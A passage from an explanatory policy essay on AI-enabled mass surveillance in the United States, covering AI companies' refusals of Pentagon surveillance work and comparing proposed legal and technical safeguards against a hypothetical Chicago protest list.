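An AI company can act faster than legislatures or courts because it doesn't need a majority or a test case. It can refuse a use as soon as its staff see what a new model can do. Anthropic's exclusions applied to the Pentagon's use of Claude while Congress considered bills on purchased data without passing any.

Refusing can also help establish a norm. OpenAI says that several other leading AI companies broadly share its red lines. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, their competitor. Within days of Anthropic's statement about purchased data, OpenAI's contract explicitly mentioned it. Public criticism probably caused that change, but Anthropic's refusal had given the critics a standard for judging OpenAI.

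A company's refusal may not last, because the company can drop a limit as quickly as it adopted it, without a vote or a public hearing. Anthropic had already agreed to give up most of its restrictions on military use before the dispute became public. It could drop the rest under a new chief executive or after a bad financial year.

The norm may also weaken now that companies have seen how much money they could lose by refusing. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts after the designation, and the company estimated that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, while the disputed contract was worth at most $200 million. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic says the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply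 Risk Ban*. Anthropic has an obvious interest in saying so, but other companies' boards can also compare the potential losses with the value of a contract.

### Who elected Anthropic?

The Pentagon's supporters object that a private company should not decide what a government may do. The appeals court took a similar view, writing that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks. Voters can remove a president but have no say over Amodei. A company that refuses surveillance could later refuse something most citizens want, or make exceptions for politicians it likes.

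Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer argued in court that if Claude doesn't meet the government's needs, the government can simply not buy it. On this view, a company that declines work controls only its own conduct. Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, also accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a company may "criticize the government and decline its business", but he objects to a company selling the military an essential tool and keeping control over lawful uses of it.

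That objection is strong against approval by telephone, because an officer would need a company executive's permission for a decision that may be urgent. It is much weaker against a fixed rule that both sides know before they sign, because officials can then plan around the rule or hire another company. The objection would be stronger if only one company made a model good enough for the job, since its refusal would then be close to a veto. In February, however, Hegseth said he had many other vendors to choose from.

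### Can anyone check?

Amodei's statement doesn't specify how many people have to be watched before surveillance becomes "mass". A search covering everyone who attended one protest might involve 5,000 people, and Anthropic and the Pentagon could easily disagree about whether that counted. The disagreement might never come up, because Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude. The software for government users gave each request a risk score, but Anthropic had no access to the scores, and the software couldn't block anything. Courts and journalists would find it harder still to learn what happens on a classified network.

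A contractual limit has some value even if outsiders can't check it. An analyst who gets an improper order can point to the contract, and so can an inspector or a whistleblower. But this depends on someone inside being willing to object. OpenAI's arrangement uses the company's own staff and filters, which give it a better chance of discovering a violation, though it would then have to choose between losing a customer and keeping quiet. Brown, who works at an AI lab, wrote that people's safety should not depend on "trust in AI labs or intelligence agencies".

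### Replacing the company that refuses

Refusal stops surveillance only if the government can't get the same work done elsewhere. OpenAI signed an agreement on the day Anthropic was banned, and eight companies had agreements by May. Even if all of them refused, an agency could still download an open-weight model, which anyone can run on their own computers without the developer's permission or knowledge.

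How much a company's refusal matters depends on the task. Reading and sorting messages doesn't require the best model. Running everything Americans write through a cheap model would cost about $93 million a year, and the Pentagon could still easily afford it if the best suppliers refused and the cost tripled. Refusal would cause more delay in work that only the most capable models can do, such as following a complicated investigation through many databases without help. Replacing a model already in use also takes time, which is why the Pentagon allowed itself six months to remove Claude.

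One company's refusal will therefore probably slow mass surveillance a little, and perhaps lower its quality, but not prevent it. If every leading company refused, the delay would be longer, but each would know that a rival could win the contract by giving in.

### Everyone outside the United States

These red lines protect Americans, who make up about 4% of the world's population, but almost no one else. Amodei's statement supports using AI for lawful foreign intelligence, and OpenAI's ban covers only "U.S. persons and nationals". In American surveillance law, "U.S. persons" normally includes permanent residents but not people on temporary visas. OpenAI's clause would therefore probably not protect foreign students whose posts the State Department wants to review, even if it applied to that department.

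One reply is that a government has most power over the people it can arrest, tax and prosecute, so domestic surveillance is the greater threat to freedom. Democracies also need to find out what hostile governments are planning. These are good reasons for different rules, but they don't justify having no limit on surveillance of ordinary people abroad. The United States can't arrest a family in another country, but it could bomb their street because of a mistaken link in a database. After OpenAI signed its agreement, Sarah Shoker, who used to lead the company's geopolitics team, said the biggest losers were ordinary people and "civilians in conflict zones", TechRadar reports.

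## Which new safeguards are proposed, and would they work?

An AI company that refuses surveillance work can slow it down but not prevent it, so most reformers want binding laws. Some proposals would limit how long agencies keep data or stop them from buying it. Others would restrict how officials search data, combine it with other records or have AI analyse it.

To compare these safeguards, suppose 5,000 people protest outside a federal building in Chicago. A federal law enforcement agency buys a month of phone locations for the city from a data broker and asks an AI to list everyone who attended. The software picks out the phones that were near the building during the protest, finds where each one is kept overnight, and looks up who lives there. If the broker's data includes one phone in five, the list will include about 1,000 protesters, along with some people who were nearby for other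 reasons. The agency doesn't seek a warrant because agencies believe they don't need one for data they buy.

### Deleting camera records sooner

In autumn 2026 Congress argued mostly about license plate cameras. Focal News' *Bipartisan Push in Congress to Rein In License Plate Cameras* (2026) counted at least nine proposals to limit or ban such technology that were pending or expected by 10 November. None has become law. These are the main ones:

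| Bill | Sponsors | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Stop Flock Abuse Act | Sen. Josh Hawley (Republican) | require deletion after 10 days, written approval before a search and regular audits, and ban face recognition on the cameras |
| Ban Flock Act | Sens. Bernie Sanders (independent) and Jeff Merkley (Democrat), Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez (Democrat) | ban federal use, and limit many federal grants to governments that prohibit plate readers |
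| Flock-Off Act | Rep. Thomas Massie (Republican) | ban federal funding of plate readers and biometric cameras |
| FLAFO Act | Rep. Greg Steube (Republican) | make most federal agencies get a warrant to use networked plate readers, except in emergencies and missing-person cases |
| Protection Against Mass Surveillance Act | Rep. Tim Burchett (Republican) | ban federal agencies from using automated systems that identify, track or record individuals |

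Hawley's 10-day limit would reduce the average number of stored sightings of each American from 57 under 30-day retention to 19, based on Marlow's average of 57 scans a month. The limit is looser than the seven-day standard Flock adopted in August. But Smalley (2026), in *Bipartisan backlash to ALPRs grows as two high-profile bills are introduced*, reports that Flock still lets departments keep data for 30 days in many cases, which the bill would end.

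The main objection to short limits on keeping records is that police often learn about a crime late. If a family comes home from a two-week holiday to a burgled house, the records of the burglar's car might already be gone. An exception for evidence in open cases wouldn't help, because no case was open when the records were deleted. Congress could estimate how much short limits would hinder police by asking them how old the records they used to solve cases were.

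AI also weakens deletion rules. Software can examine each record as it arrives and save only a conclusion, such as "attended the rally". A rule that required deleting the original records but not the conclusions would leave the most sensitive information on file.

The ACLU published a model law in February with strict rules for license plate readers, but by September it was telling senators that the best protection was a ban. The Ban Flock Act comes closest to a ban. Cities that kept their plate readers would lose money from five federal departments, including Transportation and Housing, according to *Progressives and Republicans Introduce Competing Bills to Rein In Flock Cameras* (Ludwig, 2026). Congress could later allow particular uses, with the data deleted after 48 hours. But a city willing to give up the grants could keep its cameras, and so could private companies. States might also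 challenge the bill, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2012 that Congress may not threaten them with losing so much money that they have no real choice.

Supporters of the cameras say a ban would lead to deaths. One supporter, Wilson, is quoted by the Ohio House as saying the cameras had caught "thousands and thousands" of criminals and found lost children and old people. He would rather punish misuse. Misusing some other Ohio police databases is already a felony. Penalties would deter only officers who expect to be caught, and the Milwaukee case suggests that many could expect to get away with it.

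Careless drafting could also ban cameras that lawmakers didn't mean to target. King (2026) warns in *Republican Anti-Flock Bill Might Ban All Automated Traffic Enforcement* that one funding bill could affect red-light and speed cameras, which can make enforcement fairer by issuing fines automatically.

None of these limits on plate cameras would stop the agency from making the Chicago list, because it is using phone data. Even if it used license plates, it could run the search on Monday, well within any of the proposed time limits. Deleting data quickly mainly protects people from a later government that wants to look up what they did years ago.

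### Stopping agencies from buying data

The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would stop the agency from buying the phone locations. Members of both parties first introduced it in 2021. The House passed it by 219 votes to 199 in April 2024, but it stalled in the Senate, according to *Vectors for Federal Access to Personal Data* (2026), a presentation published by California's privacy agency, CPPA. In 2025 Montana became the first state to pass a version of it.

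Two larger bills now include it, and both are still in committee. The House bill, the *Protect Liberty and End Warrantless Surveillance Act of 2026*, has been there since 5 March. Two Democrats and two Republicans introduced the Senate bill, the *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026*, on 12 March.

The Senate bill would bar federal law enforcement agencies from obtaining personal data about Americans, or anyone else in the United States, "in exchange for anything of value". They could still buy information other than locations and biometric data if the seller swore under penalty of perjury that people had chosen to make it public. Agencies also could not use data that another part of government had bought for them. This would close a workaround similar to the one immigration agents have used in asking local police to search cameras. Agencies could not use illegally bought data in court.

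This would stop the Chicago purchase. The agency could still ask a judge for a geofence warrant, but it would need evidence of a crime, and courts haven't settled when such warrants are valid. Chicago's own police could still buy the same data, because the Senate bill's purchase ban covers only federal agencies. The ban also has an exception that lets an agency buy a large dataset if it can't reasonably exclude Americans' data, as long as it removes that data before using the rest. An agency might misuse this exception with a worldwide dataset, but it could hardly do so with one that covers only Chicago.

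Congress could ban the sale of this data to everyone if opponents object that the FBI should be free to buy what any advertiser can. A Senate bill from July, listed in PolicySoup's *S. 4946* (2026), would stop brokers from selling certain sensitive data. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, wants Congress to restrict what brokers may collect and keep as well.

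A ban on buying data would be fairly easy to enforce because each purchase leaves a contract and an invoice. But someone would first have to list the data agencies already own. According to the Brennan Center (2026), a legal research and advocacy organization, a working group set up by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence warned that no one in the intelligence agencies knew exactly what data the agencies had bought or how they used it.

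### A warrant to read Americans' messages

The Government Surveillance Reform Act would also extend Section 702 for four years and add a warrant rule. Officials could still search the collected messages for a particular American, but they would need a warrant or a surveillance court order to read the results. The rule would protect anyone in the United States, including foreign students, whom the protections in OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon probably don't cover. The Security and Freedom Enhancement (SAFE) Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Mike Lee introduced in 2024, took a similar approach. Both bills make an exception for emergencies.

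Under the Reform Act, officials could read messages without a warrant to prevent an imminent death or serious injury, but would have to explain why to the surveillance court and Congress within 14 days. The bill also makes exceptions for people who consent and for defence against cyberattacks.

Intelligence officials say the whole program is vital. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community, reports the government's claim that more than 60% of the President's Daily Brief relies on Section 702. But that figure is about collecting foreigners' messages, which the bill would continue. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reported in 2023 that agencies had not shown the searches for Americans were nearly as valuable as the program overall, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Security Without a Blank Check*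 (2026).

A better argument against requiring warrants is that the FBI has cut its searches for Americans without them. By its own count, these fell 94%, from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, under tighter internal rules, some of which Congress wrote into law in 2024. However, the 2025 figure was a third higher than 2024's, and FBI officials still approve the searches themselves. If the bureau's leaders wanted to search for protesters, as agents did after George Floyd's murder, an internal check might not stop them.

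A warrant rule is also more practical now that the FBI runs only about 20 of these searches a day, and many presumably find nothing. The rule would still hinder some investigations early on, when agents may have only a tip about someone and reading that person's messages could show whether it is worth pursuing. A judge would probably refuse a warrant at that stage, and the exceptions would cover only some of these cases.

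The bill partly closes the gap that language models open in the existing restrictions. The new rule would also apply when a "significant purpose" of the search is to retrieve information about people in the United States, even if nobody types a name. An official who asked a model to summarise every message about the Chicago protest would therefore probably need a warrant. The bill also attributes automated searches and reading to the official who started them, which makes it harder to argue, as Posner did, that software can't invade anyone's privacy.

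It is less clear what would happen if a model scanned the entire collection for signs of foreign terrorism and reported on some Americans. The official could say that finding Americans was not the purpose.

The rule would not affect the list, because the agency made it from location data it had bought. The rule would apply if the agency then looked for the protesters' messages.

### Keeping databases apart

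To put names to the phones, the agency has to combine the broker's data with other records. The main American law on this is the Privacy Act of 1974, which Congress passed after Watergate. It limits how federal agencies share records about people and requires them to publish descriptions of the databases they keep. Law professor Hannah Bloch-Wehba (2026) argues in *To Unmake the Surveillance State, Rethink the Privacy Act* that the act urgently needs broader coverage and independent oversight.

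There is a strong case for broadening the Act, which protects only citizens and permanent residents. Most of its rules apply only to databases from which an agency retrieves records by name or another personal identifier, so an AI search for "everyone near this building on Saturday" might fall outside them. Agencies can also share records for any "routine use" they have announced, if it is compatible with the reason they collected the data.

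The Act already forbids agencies to keep records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, and a list of protesters, as in the Chicago case, is plainly such a record. But the ban doesn't apply when the record is relevant to an authorised law enforcement activity. If somebody broke a window during the protest, the agency would say it was investigating that. Congress could narrow the exception to people the agency individually suspected, and the list would then be illegal however the agency had obtained the data.

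The objection to separating databases is that combining them catches fraud, the stated aim of President Trump's 2025 order to share data. A state can save money without hurting anyone by comparing benefit claims with death records, and reform wouldn't have to prevent this. Since 1988 Congress has required agencies to sign and publish agreements before matching many kinds of benefit records by computer, and it could extend that requirement to policing and immigration. A petition on Resistbot, an online service for writing to Congress, goes further, asking for a court order before any agency gets continuing bulk access to another's records. It had only about 1,100 signatures, but such a rule would have sent the agreement between the IRS and ICE to a judge first.

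### Limiting the analysis itself

Few of the bills directly restrict analysis, the step that AI has changed most. The Facial Recognition Act does, but only for one technique. Representative Ted Lieu introduced it in July 2025, and it has not advanced since. According to congress.wiki's *Facial Recognition Act of 2025* (2025), police would need a court order to search for a face in databases of identified photos, with limited emergency exceptions. The government already has many of these photos, such as mugshots and driver's license pictures, so the bill would restrict what police may do with data they hold lawfully.

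Congress could extend this approach to other data by treating AI analysis of a population as a search. For example, a law might require a court order before an agency uses software to pick individuals out of data about people it doesn't already suspect. Such a requirement would cover the Chicago list whether the data came from a broker, cameras or the agency's own files. Courts could adopt the same rule by building on the Baltimore and Oklahoma rulings, but trial judges already disagree about license plates, so it might take many years.

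But a general rule would affect a lot of ordinary government work. Tax officials use software to find suspicious returns among millions, and few people think a judge should approve each run. Congress could exempt such programs one by one, after stating what each may look for and what officials may do with the results. That would take a lot of drafting, and agencies would lobby for broad exemptions.

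A narrow ban would be easier to write. Congress could forbid agencies to use software to list people by their political opinions or their attendance at lawful protests. An agency could still investigate a broken window, but it would have to start from the crime, for instance by asking a judge for data on phones that were beside the window in the minute it broke. Burchett's bill is much broader. It bans automated systems that can "identify, track, or record individuals", which might include an ordinary security camera in a federal building, depending on how courts read "automated".

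Whatever its wording, a rule on analysis is harder to enforce than a ban on purchases. An official can type a question into a system the agency already owns, and nobody outside the agency will know unless the system keeps a record.

### Who would check?

Most of the proposals depend on search logs. The Government Surveillance Reform Act would require a record of every Section 702 search, including the terms used, the date, the official's identity and the facts that justified the search. Hawley's bill would require police officers to get written approval before a license plate search.

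Officers can easily get around a weak requirement to give a reason for each search. According to the ACLU, Flock introduced a tool in June 2025 that it said would block impermissible searches, but officers found that it accepted "hehehe" as a reason. Flock then replaced the text box with a menu, which let officers choose an acceptable reason whether or not it was true. A statement of facts is harder to fake than a menu choice, especially if auditors compare a sample of statements with case files. For AI systems, the log would also need to include the full question and the number of people in the answer, since one question can produce a thousand names.

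Someone independent has to read the logs. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board did this well when it reviewed the NSA's phone records. Americans for Responsible Innovation writes that the board has since been gutted and can no longer issue critical reports. The same could happen to a new watchdog inside the executive branch. The Resistbot petition suggests placing one in the legislative branch, where the president would have less control over it. It would still depend on agencies to hand over their records.

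Public reporting helps too, but it can conflict with privacy. Hawley's bill would shield drivers' data from public records requests. This is sensible, because otherwise a violent husband could request records of his wife's movements. But if the final wording also covered police search logs, it would hide the kind of evidence that revealed the searches for protesters. A House bill, H.R. 9716, would have the attorney general keep a list of the surveillance devices that state and local police use, according to the Congressional Research Service.

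The *Government Surveillance Transparency Act of 2026*, a Senate bill from February, would require the government to notify targets of criminal surveillance orders, but it allows a delay because investigators worry that notice will warn suspects. The Chicago agency never got a court order, so the bill would not require it to tell anyone on the list. A useful rule for AI surveillance would also have to require notice after a search of purchased data, at least for people the agency went on to investigate.

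Several cities, including Seattle and Oakland, require the city council to approve new surveillance technology before police use it. This gives residents a say over systems police might otherwise buy without a public vote. Smalley, citing the Washington Post, reports that officials in St. Lucie County, Florida, discovered 14 Flock cameras they hadn't known about or issued permits for.

Local approval can fall short because a camera's software can change after the vote. A council that approved a license plate reader in 2022 may now have a system that finds people by their clothes. Councils could require a new vote whenever a vendor adds a way to search or share the data. But they have no power over a federal agency that buys phone location data.

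### Encryption and data that stays on the phone

Unlike all these laws, technical protections still work if officials break the rules. End-to-end encryption scrambles a message so that only the sender and the recipient can read it, and the company carrying it has nothing readable to hand over. When a grand jury subpoenaed the messaging service Signal in October 2026, Signal could provide only the dates when a user had opened an account and last connected, according to anoni.net's article.

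Even with encryption, many services still record who contacted whom and when, which may be enough to map a protest's organisers. Someone using an undercover account in the group chat can read the messages like any other member. Users who lose their password or phone may lose their data for good, because the company can't restore it.

Companies can protect users by not holding their data. Google moved location history onto users' own phones, which put it beyond the reach of geofence warrants almost a year before the *Chatrie* ruling. This also protects criminals, since police might never have identified the Virginia bank robber without Google's records. That is a real loss, although police could still search a suspect's phone with a warrant.

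The Chicago agency bought its data from a broker, and brokers get locations from many ordinary apps. Google's change would therefore make little difference to the list unless most of those apps did the same. For now, protesters can protect themselves better by denying apps access to their location or leaving their phones at home.

### Which proposals would stop the protest list?

| Proposal | Effect on the list | Why |
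|---|---|---|
| Limits on plate cameras | none | the agency uses phones |
| Ban on buying personal data | stops it | the agency can't get the locations without a court |
| Warrant to read Americans' messages | none | the list uses no messages |
| Narrower police exception in the Privacy Act | stops it | the list would be an illegal record |
| Court order for analysing a population | delays or stops it | a judge has to approve the search |
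| Ban on listing protesters | stops it | no judge could approve it |
| Search logs and outside audits | only reveal it | the auditors see the search afterwards |
| Notice of court orders | none | there was no order |
| Local approval | none | the agency is federal |
| Encrypted messages | none | apps still share locations |
| Locations kept on phones | stops it if most apps do this | brokers would have little to sell |

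These effects assume that the agency obeys the law. If it doesn't, only the technical protections would stop it, and logs would reveal the violations only if the agency kept them honestly. The measures also work better together. A purchase ban doesn't cover data the agency already has. A rule on analysis does, but it is hard to enforce, and logs help enforce it.

### After the midterms

All these federal bills will expire when the current Congress ends in early January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both houses, but President Trump can still veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house.

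Section 702 is the best opportunity for reformers because the administration wants Congress to renew it. The current court certification runs out on 17 March 2027, and some supporters of the program want to renew it before the new members of Congress arrive. Baratta (2026) reports in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that Republican senator Mike Rounds plans to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, also wants to act quickly because he expects "a very different 702" next year.

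More than 25 civil society groups wrote to Congress on 12 November to oppose adding the renewal to the defence bill. As of 18 November, negotiators had not decided whether to do so. Senator Ron Wyden, who has sought a warrant rule for years, told The Intercept that he had never felt so close to real reform (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). In April 2024, a warrant amendment failed in the House on a tie of 212 to 212.

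If the renewal waits until next year, reformers could add the purchase ban too. *Closing the Data Broker Loophole*, a fact sheet from the Project On Government Oversight, urges Congress to do this at least for phone locations and metadata. The ban probably has the best chance of becoming law among the measures that would stop the Chicago list, because the House has passed it once. The administration may resist, because the FBI director has defended buying such data.

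The license plate bills have unusually broad support. Steube told Focal News that limiting the cameras was "one of the very few things that Bernie Sanders and I agree upon". Reason's *A new bill reflects the bipartisan backlash against Flock-enabled mass surveillance* (2026) reports that recent surveys also show resistance across the political spectrum to widespread use of the cameras. But the bills' sponsors disagree about whether to ban the cameras or limit them, and people who dislike the cameras may too.

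Democratic control doesn't guarantee a ban either. In May a House committee rejected an amendment that would have denied federal highway money to places that use license plate readers. Demand Progress' *Rick Larsen Helps Sink Bipartisan Ban on Flock License Plate Cameras* (2026) reports that Larsen, a Democrat, cast a key vote against it.

States may move faster. More than a dozen already have laws on police technologies such as face recognition, drones and plate readers, according to a Stateline report by Amanda Watford. These laws can restrict local police and what they share, but a state generally can't control what a federal agency buys.
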